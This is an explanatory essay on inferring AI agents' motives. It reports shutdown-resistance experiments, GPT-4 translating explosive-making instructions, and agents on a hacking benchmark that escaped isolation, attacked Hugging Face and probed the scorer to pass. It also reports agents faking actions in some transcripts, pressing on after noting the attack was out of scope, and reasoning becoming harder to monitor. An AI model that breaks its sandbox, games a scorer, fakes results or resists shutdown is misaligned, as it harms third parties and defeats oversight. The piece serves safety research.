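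In one experiment, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, it agreed and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

The test went wrong in a more serious case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, at a user's request. The researchers then fixed the outcome in advance by having the user add that he already knew how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives.

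Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach him that. Or it may have understood from the start, and the new wording may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In both cases, the new wording did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general problem with testing language models through their prompts, including in the shutdown experiments. Telling a model that another program will finish its maths problems might also lead it to suspect a test. Researchers could check for this by using several wordings, and by having the other program visibly solve the problems instead of just telling the model that it will.

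### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

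OpenAI's early account of the Hugging Face incident was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, which evaluates AI agents, published a different explanation in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts. They judged that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

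The best evidence for this is that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they held back from submitting these flags. They believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. OpenAI had not included this check, and METR understands that the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. The published benchmark does include such a check, as a reader pointed out in a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, so the belief was reasonable.

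This amounts to an accidental version of Ward and colleagues' test. The flags were guaranteed and the agents attacked anyway, so they were not attacking to get flags. They might still have wanted worked solutions, which would show how to obtain a flag legitimately. But many were already confident, with some reason, that their own task had no solution. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

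METR also looked at what the agents wrote. It had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason that each one expressed. The middle column below gives the results. The last column is not METR's, but follows from asking what would satisfy each motive:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | What should end the agent's interest |
|---|---|---|
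| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | A full account of how the scorer works |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 | A solution, or proof that there is none |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 | Enough access from somewhere else |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 | Nothing in particular |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 | A message cancelling the assignment |
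| Resetting the program it had to exploit | 25 | Evidence that Hugging Face doesn't control that program |
| Helping other agents | 21 | Success for the others as well |

Nearly every agent expressed both of the rival motives in the first two rows, so those rows hardly help to distinguish between them. When the AI analysts had to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent.

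One agent's later behaviour also fits the table. This agent had coordinated much of the earlier work and hoped Hugging Face was involved in running the programs the agents had to exploit. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Its transcript ended soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of time.

### How far the evidence goes

METR had no time to inspect the classifications carefully, and it says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other runs for reasons unrelated to finding a solution. The sample also covers only one hour. The search for a way into Hugging Face seems to have begun two days earlier, when one agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. That looks more like an interest in other runs than in the scorer.

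The AI analysts are a further weakness. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. The other 95 per cent or so were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not question it or rerun it under different conditions. Critics on LessWrong objected to this, to the narrow list of questions, and to OpenAI's power to redact the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

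Without the research model, nobody could run the obvious experiment of telling the agents truthfully that no one would check how they got their flags. An agent that wanted only to get past the scorer should then submit its flag and stop, while one that wanted to explore should carry on. The experiment would not distinguish an interest in the scorer from an interest in solutions, because both were probably means to a passing score, much as staying on was a means to finishing the maths problems. To do that, researchers would have to supply one and withhold the other. They could try this in a sealed simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol, although its motives may differ from those of the research model.

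A passing score may not have been the agents' only goal, because they sometimes risked their own runs to help the others. But many of the agents that did so thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early. One that agreed to give up its run, with a large budget left, wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". By contrast, an agent that was about to submit its work cancelled an experiment that might have helped the others, after estimating the risk to its own task at more than 10 per cent. The sacrifices would be better evidence of altruism if the agents that made them had still expected to pass.

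The motives also call for different precautions. If the agents were seeking solutions, companies should guard their datasets more closely. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer, removing impossible tasks from benchmarks and explaining the scoring might do more good. METR believes the impossible tasks did drive the agents to look widely for ways to cheat. Such an agent might behave well on ordinary work until it met a task it couldn't complete honestly, and the user would then have good reason to watch it.

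### What an agent writes before it acts

Both investigations relied on the agents' written reasoning, which is natural but imperfect evidence of their intentions. The driving models often wrote a reason that had little effect on their path. A language-model agent's reasoning could similarly leave out what caused its actions. One researcher told METR that some training had rewarded agents for collaborating with each other. This could help explain why so many joined the attack so readily, but an agent would not necessarily mention it, just as people explaining why they helped a neighbour may not mention their upbringing.

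The agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case was in one respect more trustworthy than the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions or results that an agent had faked, mostly in small tests. Yet the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

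Even honest reasoning can be hard to use as evidence of an agent's intentions. The agents wrote in a clipped shorthand, and the investigators sometimes had to mark parts of a passage as guesswork. Explicit decisions were also better evidence of what an agent would do than expressions of doubt. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another agent refused on ethical grounds, and the first appears to have dropped the idea.

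It is therefore safer to treat written reasoning as a source of hypotheses. Google DeepMind's researchers did this when they read Gemini's reasoning, guessed why it resisted, and changed the prompt to test that guess. The same approach would work for any belief an agent mentions. If an agent writes that the scorer will read its transcript, researchers can correct that belief and see whether the agent's plans change.

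Using a model's written reasoning to test its motives depends on people being able to follow that reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing. Less monitorable reasoning offers fewer hypotheses and fewer warnings, though it is not necessarily false. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* raised the separate worry that when hundreds of agents cooperate, no single transcript may reveal what they are doing together. The commenter also worried that the person responsible will probably see only summaries written by other models, and that these summaries may be too charitable.

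### Anecdotes about apes and agents

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They warn AI researchers against repeating these mistakes.

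The Hugging Face transcripts are full of material that could mislead in this way. When one agent found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which easily brings to mind someone lonely. One of the investigators explained on LessWrong that they were more likely to look at the reasoning where an agent had made a large advance, so the excerpts probably contain more excitement than the transcripts as a whole. METR's counts are better evidence than excerpts, but they have no comparison group. The shutdown experiments come closer to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for, because they report how often models resisted under each of several wordings. Those figures still measure only how often a model interfered, so researchers have to infer the motive by comparing conditions.

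Harmful behaviour needs a response whatever its motive. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, more than a month before METR published its view of their motives. Likewise, an operator who can't end a session has the same immediate problem whether the model's goal is to survive or to finish its arithmetic. Motives matter more when engineers choose a lasting remedy, since clearer wording helps if the model has misread its instructions but may do little if its goal is to complete the task regardless. Until engineers know the motive, they can build a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot reach, which would work for every motive in the table.
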